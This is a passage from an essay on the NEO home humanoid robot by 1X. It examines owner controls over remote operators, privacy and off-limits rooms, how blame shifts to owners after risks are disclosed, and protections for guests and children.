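NEO shows how these kinds of control might look in a product. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) announced in April that full-scale production had begun in Hayward, California. The first robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, with customer shipments planned for later in 2026. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gives the end of the year as the target for the first private customers in the United States. Shipments to other countries are to start in 2027 at the earliest, according to the launch announcement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), *NEO Home Robot*. Neither 1X's April announcement nor *1X NEO* describes a delivery to a customer, so the features below are best read as 1X's plans, not as controls that owners have tested.

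The table compares what journalists have reported with what 1X states on its own website.

| Feature | Control it gives the owner | Stated by 1X itself? |
|---|---|---|
| List of chores with set times | Choosing the task | Yes |
| No cooking at first | None, because 1X sets this limit | Yes |
| Scheduled sessions with a remote operator | Who may see and steer | Yes |
| Approval before the operator connects | Who may see and steer | Only the scheduling |
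| Lights that show when a person is steering | None directly, but they help people notice a session | Only that the lights show the robot's status |
| Rooms declared off limits | Limits in advance | Not in its feature lists |
| Steering by app and virtual-reality headset | Interrupting, if the owner has the equipment at hand | Yes, but only as a way to pilot the robot |
| Opting out of sharing data | Part of what 1X learns from the home | Yes, in its published answers to questions |

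The limit on cooking is the clearest case of a maker deciding for the owner. 1X explains in *Neo Cooking with Nick* that it wants NEO to gain experience with safer tasks before it handles sharp or hot objects. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, describes cooking as completely blocked at first.

For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee, called an Expert, who steers the robot. 1X's product page says that NEO works autonomously by default, but The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that operators will do most of the work at first. If that is right, the choice of who may steer the robot affects most early chores, not just the occasional difficult one. SMARTmania describes an early press test in which NEO, even with a person steering, took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing and nearly fell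 over while closing a dishwasher.

According to SMARTmania, the owner has to schedule a session and then admit the Expert by voice or phone when the time comes. The owner can therefore still refuse if plans change, for instance because a friend has come to stay. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes a looser arrangement, in which owners use an app to set time windows when operators may take control. An owner who has opened a window for the whole afternoon may not know when an operator is looking.

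SMARTmania says the lights on NEO's ears change colour while an Expert is connected, and Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* attributes a similar promise to 1X. The company's order page says only that the lights communicate the robot's state, such as battery and attention. An owner who is out can't see the lights, so they would need a phone alert or a log of each session to find out that an Expert had connected.

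Reports also differ on what an off-limits room means. The Robot Report writes that NEO will never enter one. Ynetnews writes that NEO is not allowed to enter one under remote control. Under the first rule, an off-limits bedroom stays private, but the robot never cleans it. Under the second, the robot may still go in on its own with its cameras on. Buyers who plan to mark a bedroom off-limits need to find out which rule applies.

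Owners have limited control over what their robot learns. 1X says that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Opting out lets them withhold data from their own home, but they still can't choose what their robot learns from other homes through software updates. 1X also says that its newer model lets NEO collect its own data and master new skills by itself. The way a robot handles paper, for example, could therefore change even after its owner opts out.

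All these settings depend on the robot's security. Børnich has acknowledged that there is always a risk of a breach, according to The Jerusalem Post. An intruder who got past the approval step could see the home and move things in it.

### Blame after a disclosure

An owner who knows a robot's limits is easier to blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

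One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator on their panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. They reasonably concluded that the valve was shut.

A home robot could put its owner in a similar position. Suppose the screen shows "I may drop fragile objects," the owner taps "I understand," and the robot breaks a neighbour's glass. The tracing condition seems satisfied because the owner knew the risk and accepted it, even though the glass may have slipped without warning, too fast for anybody watching to save it.

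Contracts can make this worse. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state that performance data and other information from the company are only general illustrations, not a warranty. They also cap the company's liability under those terms at the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. These terms cover the pre-order, and buyers must later agree to separate terms of sale, which may differ. If those terms took the same approach, owners would bear the consequences of relying on figures that the company did not guarantee.

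Defenders of disclosure can reply that secrecy would be worse. An owner who knows nothing about the robot is still the nearest person when it breaks something, and has had no chance to prevent the damage. The Three Mile Island operators had too little accurate information.

They can also distinguish between the owner's choice and the robot's failure. It is fair to hold owners responsible for letting a robot handle a neighbour's glass when they know it drops glasses. But disclosure doesn't make them responsible for the gripper's design or the data that trained the policy, which they did not choose. Makers also keep their legal duties, whatever the owner agrees to on a screen.

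A third reply is that good records would show what each party could have done. A log could include the warning the owner saw, who was steering, when the first sign of trouble appeared and whether anyone tried to stop the robot. If the gripper closed badly five seconds before the drop while a remote operator was steering, the log would be evidence against the operator or the maker. But the company would hold most of this evidence, so owners would need a right to see it.

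These replies work best when the company disclosed a specific risk and the owner had a reasonable alternative. An owner can act on "May drop wet glasses" if it is shown before the robot starts, while "May cause damage" on page 30 of a contract mainly protects the company. An owner who could easily have washed the glass by hand took an avoidable risk, but someone who can't stand at a sink had much less of a choice.

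The threat of blame may also change how people use a robot in ways that have little to do with its ability. One of Li and Porfirio's participants wanted the robot to take medicine to the doctor rather than the patient "in order to avoid liability." Owners who expect to be blamed may likewise refuse help they could safely use.

### Guests and children

Visitors haven't agreed to what the owner has accepted. They haven't read the robot's record or approved the remote session, and they may not know what the coloured lights mean. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the 1X employee can hear through NEO as well as see, so a session can also expose a private conversation in the next room.

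1X promises to blur people in the video. Ynetnews reports that the company will blur the face of anyone who doesn't wish to appear, which would help only visitors who know about the camera and ask to be blurred. Blurring people also doesn't hide their voices or a letter left on a table.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which buyers accept when they pre-order, is written mainly for the company's website. Its list of the information 1X collects doesn't mention the robot's cameras, other members of the household or guests. It says that the website is not directed at children and that 1X does not knowingly collect their personal information. A robot working in a home with children will film them, so 1X needs separate rules for what its robots record in homes.

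Visitors will also judge the robot by its looks. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human-like body and movements lead people to expect understanding and social skills that the robot may not have. A grandparent who hasn't seen NEO drop things, as its owner has, may hand it a baby's bottle of hot milk. A child may try to climb on it or ask it to fetch something from a high shelf. NEO takes spoken requests, but neither its product page nor its launch announcement explains whether it treats a child's requests differently from an adult's.

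Liu and colleagues argue that designers must consider under whose authority a humanoid acts, as well as whether it can act safely. The same issue arises under the tracking condition, because the owner's reasons are not the only relevant ones. An owner may risk their own vase or let an operator see their kitchen, but they can't make that choice for a guest who doesn't want a stranger listening. Parents should also be more cautious on behalf of a small child than on their own.

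Guests need to know that the robot has cameras, whether a person is watching through them, and how to stop the robot, but they don't need a table of success rates. The owner can tell them at the door, and the robot could also say it aloud when it meets someone new. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot with an ordinary word, without an account or an app, as long as it first puts down whatever it is holding. A child will sometimes stop it for fun, and the owner will lose a few minutes.
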